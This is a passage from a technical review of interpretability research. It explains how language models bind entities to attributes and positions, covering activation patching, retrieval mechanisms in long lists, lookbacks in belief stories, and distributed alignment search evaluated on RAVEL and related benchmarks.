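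The ordering ID does not require a relation between the box and the object. When the text said only that the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around", the correlation between the values for boxes and those for objects was only slightly lower. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly represents order, which the model can then use for binding. But these comparisons are correlations. The evidence that the model uses the direction comes from the stepping experiment, which changed only the box in the question and so does not show how the model stores order in the list itself.

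The apparently abstract tag for a pair in the 2023 result is therefore probably, at least in part, the pair's place in the order of introduction. Of the three readings, this is a role, but only in the sense of "second in the list", not "captain". Models also use other information to find an answer, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that retrieval by position alone becomes unreliable in long lists.

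### A label with two coordinates

When a text states several facts about each entity, a single ordering number can't identify which fact is meant. If Ann was born in Norway, lives in Chile and works in Kenya, "first person" could point to any of the three countries. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that the label has two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each coordinate follows the order in which the text introduces the entities or relations, and each pair of coordinates corresponds to a cell in a grid.

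A short version of *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* illustrates this with a table that is manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, followed by a brush that is designed in France and crafted in China. Manufacture is relation 1 and design is relation 2, because the text introduces them in that order with the table. The brush is entity 2, so France belongs to entity 2 and relation 2, and China to entity 2 and relation 1, even though France is mentioned first.

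In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues could decode both coordinates from a small subspace of the activations at the attributes. To test whether the models use this subspace, they asked questions by example, such as "given like table to Australia, brush to". The expected answer is "China", because the table was manufactured in Australia. They then steered the activation at "Australia" in the question from relation 1 towards relation 2. The entity in the question is still the brush, but the account now predicts "France". Across all five kinds of text they tested, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose.

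This is another reverse swap, with a relation instead of a list position. A control experiment also supports the view that the subspace is important. Pushing the activations at the attributes further along it reduced accuracy considerably, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect.

The relation coordinate is not simply the attribute's position in its sentence. Dai and colleagues left the description of the first entity unchanged and shuffled the attributes of later entities. A decoder trained on the shuffled texts still predicted the coordinates in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect fit), and steering still worked.

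The coordinate also seems to include something about the relation's meaning, as well as its order. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Within the subspace, the activations for the two jobs he does were similar to each other, as were those for the two he dislikes. This compares activations without intervening on them, so it does not show that the model uses the meaning when it answers. It suggests that "the second relation introduced" and "the place where something was designed" may be mixed together at the same site, as the name and its position are in GPT-2 small.

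The texts were synthetic, and the study did not examine what happens to an index when an entity's role changes partway through a text.

### When the text moves the occupants

Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a simple change of this kind in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Their texts start with a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then give the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." The question is which item Box R now contains, and the correct answer is the sock.

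A model could handle the swap in two ways. It could update its record as soon as it reads the instruction, linking the sock to Box R. Or it could leave the original labels unchanged and apply the swap only when it answers. Box R would then still have the first label, the swap would redirect the model from the first label to the second, and the second label would lead to the sock.

The patching results favour the second account. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the swap instruction and the question. If the model had updated the boxes' contents immediately, information about the sock should have gone through an updated representation of the box. Oh and Demberg also compared patches at the full stop after the swap with patches at the final colon, just before the answer. Patching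 at the full stop affected only the box named in the question, while patching at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes.

If this account is right, the label at "sock" records where the text introduced the sock, not which box holds it now. The role a test can detect then depends partly on the site tested. If Ann starts a story as captain and hands command to Bob halfway through, the activation at her first mention may still carry only her original label, and evidence about the current captain may appear only at later words.

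To find the heads that redirect the model, Oh and Demberg used a source text that lists Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the swap, the answer for Box R is the egg, the first item. They took the attention pattern at the final colon, which is how strongly each head attends to each earlier token, and copied it from this run into the run on the base text. For one group of heads, this raised the score of "rabbit" by 6.79. The rabbit is the first item in the base text, so the patch carried over the position "first". If it had carried over the label "Box S", it would have pointed to the sock, which was already the answer.

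The result identifies heads that influence where the model looks up its answer, but it is weaker evidence about what kind of label they use. An attention pattern is a set of weights on token positions, so copying it always transfers positions. The same limitation applies to a control in which the source text differed only in its objects. The score of the source's own object rose by just 0.26, but attention weights contain no object to copy.

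A further experiment tested the labels directly. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token. If the heads match labels, the query should contain the label to look for, and the keys should contain the labels of the boxes and objects. Oh and Demberg estimated the query and key labels by averaging over prompts with different words, as Feng and Steinhardt had done, and then switched one or both in Gemma-2-9B.

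| Change | Shift of attention towards the other pair | Shift of the scores towards the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Label in the query | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Labels in the keys | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Both | −0.12 | 1.57 |

This is another double switch. The two changes cancel for attention but only partly for the answer scores, which still shift by 1.57, about three times as much as with a random direction. The labels at the objects matter more for the answer than those at the boxes. Changing only the keys at the boxes moved attention by 1.92 but the answer scores by 0.04, while changing only the keys at the objects moved attention by 2.25 and the scores by 4.35.

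The evidence is weaker in the other models. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, but its attention shifted by only 0.26 when the query changed. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query had little effect in the predicted direction. When the query and the keys changed together, the effects did not cancel, and attention still shifted by 1.69 and 0.98 respectively. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the label mainly in the keys. They acknowledge that their averaging method could miss a label that is spread over several subspaces or is not stored as a simple added vector, so the Llama queries may contain a label that this intervention did not change.

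## Telling a list position, an entity and a pointer apart at retrieval

Most of the binding experiments so far used short texts, where the order of introduction largely explains how a model finds its answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found that order alone does not explain this. Their test separates three things an activation might carry just before the model answers: a place in the list, the person named in the question, or a pointer to the answer.

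### Three mechanisms as causal models

Suppose a text lists what four people love and ends with "What does Tim love?" Tim is fourth in the list and loves tea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could lead a language model from "Tim" to "tea" and turn each into a high-level causal model with one stored variable.

- The positional mechanism stores Tim's place in the list, fourth, and outputs the item in the fourth clause.
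- The lexical mechanism stores the word the question asks about, "Tim", finds the clause that contains it and outputs the item there.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer. Earlier layers have already worked out which item is the right one, and later layers follow the pointer to the word "tea" in the text and output it.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) summarizes them in the same way and describes the lexical mechanism as perhaps the most intuitive.

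The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with word order that arises because attention only reaches back to earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for an activation labelled "Tim". It can't answer "Who loves tea?" in the same way, because the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea, which comes later. But it can store a pointer to Tim at "tea", retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

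Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not relate their mechanisms to the entity and role readings, so this comparison is an interpretation. The positional mechanism corresponds to a role reading because anybody could be fourth, but the role is only a place in a list. The lexical mechanism corresponds to an entity reading because it tracks Tim wherever he appears in the text, although it may identify him only by name. The reflexive mechanism also tracks a particular item, but that item is the answer rather than the person named in the question.

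### A pair with four different answers

The main illustration uses these two texts.

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Unpatched answer | tea | pie |

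The patch replaces the activation at the last token of the base. If the new activation carries a list position, that position is "second", because Ann is second in the source. The second clause of the base is about Joe, so the model should answer "jam". If the activation carries "Ann", the model should find Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to the pie, the model should find the pie in Pete's clause and answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

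In the full datasets, the position each mechanism picks out varies freely from the first clause to the last.

### Results with 20 groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and two did eight more tasks. Most clauses contained three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

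The experiments always patched the last token, but the layer differed between models. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the last token carries the information used for retrieval, and from layer 19 on it carries the answer. The main experiments therefore patched the last layer before retrieval, which is layer 18 in this model.

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism explained almost all outputs when the patched place was at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20 per cent when it was in the middle. Many of the remaining outputs followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Others fitted none of the three predictions but clustered around the place the positional mechanism predicted, so position still affected them but no longer identified a single clause. For example, a patch that carried "tenth" might produce the item from the ninth or twelfth clause.

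The mechanism the model used in the middle depended on the answer's position in its clause. When the answer came first, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism, as expected from the argument about word order. When the answer came last, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, and when it came between the other two items, the model used both.

The same site in the same model can therefore support a role reading for the first clause and an entity reading for the tenth. Studies with two or three clauses could not have found this, because such lists have almost no middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of clauses from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism became steadily less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the longest text changed the results only slightly, so the number of items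 to keep apart matters most.

With much more filler, up to 500 tokens between clauses or about 10,000 in all, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the outputs spread more widely around the patched position. Almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

For their ten-item list, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features extracted from the model's activations to pick out the inputs where the positional account holds. Those inputs had an IIA of 98 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for inputs picked out by the rule based on list position. List position is therefore a good guide to where the account holds, but the activations contain further information about it.

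### Why the answer can be a weighted mixture

Counting outputs gives the impression that the model switches between mechanisms. Another possibility is that it uses all three at once and the strongest signal determines the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a combined causal model on this second idea. It gives the candidate item in each clause *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*<sub>pos</sub> × N(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub>[*i*<sub>L</sub>] × 1(*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>) + *w*<sub>ref</sub>[*i*<sub>R</sub>] × 1(*i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>)

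Here *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on *i*<sub>P</sub>, so neighbouring clauses also receive some of the positional score. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of one clause only. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on where in the list their clause is, and so does the width of the bell curve:

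σ = α(*i*<sub>P</sub>/*n*)² + β(*i*<sub>P</sub>/*n*) + γ

where *n* is the number of clauses. The fitting procedure estimates α, β, γ and the weights from the patching results.

The same set of weights can produce different verdicts, as in this invented example. The positional weight is 10, the lexical weight is 2 and the reflexive weight is 1.5. The lexical mechanism selects clause 15 and the reflexive mechanism selects clause 5. The bell curve has a width of 1 at the start of the list and 5 in the middle.

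| Place carried by the patch | Score of the item at that place | Score of the lexical item | Score of the reflexive item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tenth | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The positional item is the top answer in the first row and the lexical item is the top answer in the second, although all three signals are present in both rows and the weights are the same. The bell curve has the same total area in both rows, but in the middle of the list it is spread over many clauses. An experimenter who looked only at the top answer would conclude that the activation represents a list position in the first row and a person in the second.

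To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched Gemma-2-2B-Instruct 150 times for every combination of the three places and averaged the probabilities. With 20 clauses, this gives 20³ = 8,000 averages. They used 70 per cent of these for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. Their similarity measure is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The table gives the results for the task about musicians.

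| Causal model | Answer first in its clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position picks out one clause only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
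| Position alone, picking out one clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95, while position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. A uniform guess always overlaps a little with the actual probabilities, but a causal model that puts all its probability on one clause scores zero when the language model chooses the clause next to it.

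However, comparing 0.95 with 0.44 somewhat exaggerates the failure of position. When the positional signal is modeled as a bell curve, position alone averages about 0.76. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise, and the rest from adding the other mechanisms. The lexical and reflexive terms are still necessary, but each matters mainly for certain questions. Removing the reflexive term hurts most when the answer comes first in its clause, and removing the lexical term hurts most when the answer comes last.

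The fit does not show whether the signals combine within a single run. Each of the 8,000 distributions is an average over 150 runs, so a model that followed position in some runs and the name in others could produce similar averages. Another experiment suggests that they do combine. Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged pairs in which position and one of the other two mechanisms pointed to the same clause, and the model then consistently chose that clause. If the model followed only one mechanism in each run, it should still have sometimes chosen a neighbouring clause when it followed position for clauses in the middle of the list.

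The signals also affect one another in ways that the formula does not explicitly represent. When the lexical clause is close to the positional one, the lexical signal becomes stronger and the positional signal weaker. When the lexical clause is close to the reflexive one, the reflexive signal suppresses the lexical signal. The formula adds the three terms, and its high score means it summarizes the average output well, but the network may not compute that sum.

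### How architecture changes the mixture

All nine models in this work get information about word order from rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE builds the distance between tokens into the calculation of attention. Many newer models vary RoPE between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same patching test to 22 models from eight families, using lists of 20 items and 29 tasks.

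They compared how often the output followed each of the three mechanisms, leaving out runs that fitted none of them or in which the patch had no effect. Position had the largest share in all 13 models with uniform RoPE, while the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine hybrids. Position accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B and 22 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. But the ranges for the two groups nearly meet, with position accounting for about 37 per cent in the uniform RoPE model that relied on it least and 35 per cent in the hybrid that relied on it most.

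These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also tested small models that another group had trained identically except for their attention and position encoding. On a task about boxes, position determined 17.6 per cent of outputs in the model with uniform RoPE and 10.0 per cent in a model that used RoPE only in layers where tokens attend to their near neighbours. In a third model, which had the same restriction on attention but kept RoPE in every layer, position determined 19.4 per cent. Removing RoPE from the other layers therefore appears to cause the shift away from position. Even in the first model, 56.6 per cent of outputs followed the lexical mechanism, so uniform RoPE does not guarantee that position dominates on every task.

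A probe on the same small models suggests a reason. It decoded an item's place in the list 94.8 per cent of the time with uniform RoPE but only 82.7 per cent of the time in the hybrid, while its accuracy for the object paired with each box was about 99 per cent in both. The shift also fits the models' performance, since a model that searches by content should find everything relevant but confuse similar names. When the models had to pick one of four keys in a long text, and the keys shared two of their four words, the RoPE model scored 84.6 per cent and the hybrid 57.4. When they had to return several values for one key, the RoPE model scored 35.0 per cent and the hybrid 80.8.

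### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself

In the original pair, two hypotheses could explain the output "pie". The patched activation might hold a pointer, which later layers must follow to the word "pie" in the base text. Or it might already hold the answer "pie", in which case the patch copies the source run's output. The reflexive mechanism exists only if the first hypothesis is right.

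Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished a copied answer from a pointer by choosing a source answer that does not occur in the base. In their example, both texts ask what Ann loves. The answer is "ale" in the base, which is unchanged, and "cod" in the source. If the patch copies the answer, the model should output "cod". If the patch carries a pointer, it has no target in the base text, so the reflexive mechanism should produce nothing and the other two mechanisms should determine the output.

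They ran this control on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with questions whose answer comes first in its clause, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output the source's answer. This favours the pointer, but the model could also be avoiding words that the text doesn't contain. To test this, they patched the next layer, after retrieval had begun, and the model output the missing word. Nothing in the later layers therefore prevents such an answer.

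In a further test, the base text contained the answer, but the experimenters blocked attention from the last token to it. Patching before retrieval no longer produced the source's answer, while patching one layer later always did. The earlier activation therefore works only if the last token can attend to the answer, as expected of a pointer.

The earlier activation might still contain the answer in a form that later layers use only after finding the same word in the text. This would be hard to distinguish from a pointer, since in both cases the activation specifies what to look for and the output depends on finding it.

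The lexical mechanism passes a similar test. If the question in the source is about Max, who does not appear in the base, the base has no clause about Max to find. The model then relies on position instead and tends to answer with an item from around the same place in the list.

Blocking attention also shows that the name and the pointer reach the last token by different routes. The model can take the name directly from the question, but it has to fetch the pointer from where it stored it in the text. On the task about boxes, when the answer came first in its clause, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier mention and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, they blocked attention from the question's word to every item in the list, and accuracy was still 90 per cent.

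### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a model stores and follows pointers. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds, and it should answer "unknown" if that person could not have seen it filled.

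The basic operation is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "first character". It places one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside the payload, which is content it may need later. It places the other copy, the pointer, at the token where it will need that content. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to the later token.

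Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The proposed causal model answers it with two lookbacks:

1. It marks Carla as the second character, the cup as the second object and coffee as the second drink.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the activation at "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the mark "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token as a pointer.
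4. The pointer matches the address, and the last token receives "second drink".
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer for another lookback, which fetches the word "coffee".

The marks are ordering IDs, like those Dai and colleagues had found in lists, so the causal model makes separate predictions for the pointer and for what it fetches. To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used a source story in which all the drinks are new and Carla comes first, with tea in her cup. They then patched the last token's activation from this story into the original, where the unpatched answer was "coffee". If the activation carried the fetched word, the output should be "tea". If it still carried a pointer to the first drink, the output should be "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer in neither.

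In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any of layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore appears to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56. Other patches tested the earlier steps.

| Site | Change introduced by the patch | Predicted answer | Layers where the prediction held best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The characters and objects, with the drinks frozen | their marks for order | the other drink in the base | 20–34 |
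| The drinks | their addresses and payloads | the other drink in the base | 33–38 |
| The last token, before retrieval | the pointer to a drink | the other drink in the base | 34–52 |
| The last token, after retrieval | the fetched word | the source's drink | after 56 |

The first test must hold the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise, the change to the characters and objects would affect both the address and the pointer, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this in a separate experiment. Feng and Steinhardt's double switch of binding vectors follows the same logic.

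A lookback can also explain why a patch fails. In some stories, a sentence states whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues patched this sentence from a story in which the character can see into one in which she can't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink she would have seen. Patching the sentence alone worked from layer 10 to layer 23, while patching the later question and answer tokens alone worked only after layer 31. In between, neither patch was enough alone, but patching both together worked throughout. We would expect this if the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, since changing only one creates a mismatch. Someone patching one site at a time would have concluded that the information disappears between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback fetches the mark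 for the character being watched, but two characters are too few to settle the question.

The drinks experiment clearly favours position over the name. If the last token had carried "Carla" or "the cup", the patched model would have found Carla's cup in the base story and still answered "coffee". But the stories have only two characters, so each is at an end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found position to be reliable. They present their three mechanisms as different kinds of pointer that a lookback can use. The belief experiments show how the model follows a pointer in short stories, and the list experiments show that in longer texts the pointer may be a position, a name or a reference to the answer.

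Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They tested stories with three characters, objects and drinks only on the Qwen model, and used only stories that do not say who can see whom, because none of the three models reliably solved the ones that do. A few experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, gave similar results in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. However, the pointers there occupied different subspaces, so a subspace found in one set of stories may not carry the same information in another.

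Pointers also appear in models that take both images and text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used patching to locate 16 attention heads that compute a pointer at a word that names a shape in the user's question. Patching the queries and keys of these heads together moved the pointer in 95.0 per cent of cases. The model uses the pointer only later, at the colon before the answer, where the activation carries it in layers 23 to 29.

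## Testing whether an activation carries a whole entity or one of its parts

The people in the list and belief experiments had little more than a name and the details in the text. A language model stores many more facts about a famous city, such as its country, its continent and the language people speak there. These facts let an experimenter test whether an activation carries the whole entity or only a part of it. If a site carries the whole of Paris, replacing its activation with one from another city should change every answer that depends on which city the text is about, whereas if it carries one part, only answers about that part should change.

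Suppose the source text is "Tokyo is a large city", and the experimenter copies the activation at "Tokyo" over the activation at "Paris" in three base prompts.

| What the site carries | "Paris is in the country of" | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | France | Europe | French |
| The whole city | Japan | Asia | Japanese |
| The country only | Japan | Europe | French |
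| The continent only | France | Asia | French |
| The language only | France | Europe | Japanese |

The source contains no question, so the patch is unlikely to copy a finished answer.

The site might hold a single label for Tokyo, which later layers use to look up facts, or it might hold the country, continent and language side by side. Swapping the whole vector gives the result in the second row in either case, because one vector can carry all of these parts at once. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to swap only part of the vector. The part that carries the country is probably a subspace whose directions mix many neurons, so the experimenter has to search for it.

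### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method for this search, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, are both true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

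Suppose the base inputs are (0, 1) and the source inputs are (1, 1). Swapping in the source's first input should change the output to "true". The neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source, so swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation first turns the base's values back into (0, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". The network represents the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't match its individual neurons.

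In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a site, a high-level causal model and the number of dimensions, *k*, that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the model on a base and a source, and rotate both activations into new coordinates.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the result back and let the run continue.
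5. Compare the output with the one the causal model predicts, and adjust the rotation so that the predicted output becomes more probable. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then freeze the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

In practice, the experimenter needs to learn only the *k* directions that make up the subspace. If these are the rows of a matrix W, the swap is:

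patched activation = (I − WᵀW) × base activation + WᵀW × source activation

The first term keeps everything in the base activation that lies outside the subspace, and the second brings in the source's value inside it.

The last step matters because training optimizes the same score that the experimenter reports. For tasks about months, weekdays, hours and addition in Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) split 4,096 random pairs of prompts per task into 3,584 for training and 512 for testing. A random split of pairs can still put the same prompt in both sets, so holding out whole entities or prompt templates is stricter.

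DAS can also show that an apparent whole consists of parts. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation inside this subspace separated out the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.98, so the apparent relation was in fact a pair of words. By contrast, a small network trained to compare pairs of objects had a subspace for whether the two were equal, with an IIA of 0.99, and searching inside it for the identity of the first object gave an IIA of only 0.51, about chance. These scores come from the training data, but the difference between 0.98 and 0.51 is large.

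### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that applies the Paris and Tokyo test to five types of entity.

| Entity type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
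| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

For each attribute, a method proposes a subspace or set of features, and RAVEL gives it two scores. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the answer about that attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave answers about the other attributes unchanged. If the subspace is for country, "Japan" counts towards cause, while "Europe" and "French" count towards isolation. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

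Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on a subset of entities and prompts for which it answers well. They patched only the last token of the entity's name. The table gives each method's disentanglement score as a percentage, first on entities held out of the training and then on held-out prompt templates.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
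| Principal component analysis | directions along which activations vary most | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned features, few of which are active at once | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | directions that a classifier needs to predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | neurons, chosen by training on predicted outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | a subspace, chosen the same way | 56.5 | 57.3 |
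| Multi-task neuron mask | as above, but also trained on isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | as above, but also trained on isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The baseline for these averages is about 50. A patch with no effect would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100, and a perfect swap of the whole entity would have the reverse. Several methods therefore did no better than changing nothing, and even MDAS scored much closer to 50 than to 100.

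The separate scores for cities are more informative. These are for new cities, with patches in layer 16.

| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
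| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Ordinary DAS found a subspace for the country, but swapping it usually changed the other answers too, so the subspace seems to carry most of the information about the city. MDAS, searching the same site, found one that changed the country about two-thirds of the time and usually left the other answers unchanged. The first result therefore shows only that a search with no penalty for side effects will accept a larger subspace than necessary, not that the site holds the city as an indivisible whole. Davies and colleagues found much the same when they left out their invariance test. The separation is incomplete, since about a third of MDAS's country swaps failed to produce the source's country.

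Country and language were especially hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five methods that train on labelled attributes or predicted outputs had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model rather than in any one method. MDAS's cause score for language fell to 20.0 on new prompts. Li and colleagues also used MDAS to find their language subspace in Llama-3.1-8B. The subspace mostly failed on new examples, even though they trained MDAS on five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute.

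The result also depends on the layer. MDAS's isolation score for a city's country rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, so a site that seems to represent a whole city in a lower layer may seem to represent a collection of parts in a higher one.

A third possibility is that a swap moves several parts of a person but not the whole person, as happened with the Nobel laureates. On new laureates, swaps along the directions from principal component analysis changed the gender in 81.0 per cent of cases, the field in 78.3 per cent and the country of birth in 70.0 per cent, but the birth year in only 2.3 per cent. No other method did better on birth years. If the last token of the name had carried the whole person, the birth year should have changed as well. The model may get the birth year from the earlier tokens of the name, which the patch did not change.

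### Benchmarks and methods since RAVEL

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes three of RAVEL's city attributes in a wider benchmark for interpretability methods. Half of its base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so changing nothing and swapping the whole city should each score roughly 50%. The table gives IIA as a percentage in the best layer, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

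| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85, 83 | 67, 64 | 70, 70 |
| Neuron mask | 71, 80 | 65, 59 | 58, 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72, 72 | 56, 57 | 59, 57 |
| Whole vector | 62, 62 | 57, 53 | 56, 57 |

DAS again does best, and the country is again hard to isolate. Continents probably score higher partly by chance, because two random cities share a continent far more often than a country, and any swap between two such cities gives the right answer. The whole-vector swap also scores highest on continents.

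Sparse autoencoders, which are popular because they learn features without labels, did no better overall here than a mask over ordinary neurons. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these autoencoders, uses RAVEL's test to check whether a swap can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

Another weakness of RAVEL's first experiments is that they covered only the last token of a name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the token positions and the subspace from a description such as "the country of a city". This method set a new best result on RAVEL with Llama-3-8B. Sun and colleagues also discuss the concern that such a powerful method can create the effect it reports, and they limited its design for that reason.

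DAS also requires the experimenter to write a causal model that produces the correct answer for every swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces this causal model with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For RAVEL, the rule is that swapping the continent changes answers about the continent and leaves answers about the language alone. The targets come from the language model's own answers, so the method can also use cities that the model gets wrong. Across MIB, it performed about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. The search therefore takes less work to set up, but the RAVEL rule treats continent and language as independent, as RAVEL's isolation score does.

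### When one attribute entails another

That assumption can fail when later layers infer one attribute from another. A city in Japan must be in Asia, and its people very probably speak Japanese. Suppose a site holds only the country, and later layers work out the continent and language from it. Swapping in Japan would then produce "Japan", "Asia" and "Japanese", just as if the site held the whole city. Two failures would count against the isolation score, even though the site carries only one part. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable, and describe some of these side effects as seemingly unavoidable.

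To test whether a site carries the whole city or only its country, the experimenter can use two sources from the same country. Suppose the base prompt asks for the latitude of Paris, which is about 49 degrees, and the sources are "Tokyo is a large city" and "Sapporo is a large city". If the site carries the whole city, the answers should be about 36 with the first source and 43 with the second. If it carries only the country, both sources should give the same answer, which may be 49 or a guess typical of Japan. The same method separates country from language. Suppose the base prompt asks for the language of Tokyo, and the sources are about Toronto and Montreal. Both sources should give the same answer if the site carries only "Canada", but if it carries the language, the answers should be English for Toronto and French for Montreal.

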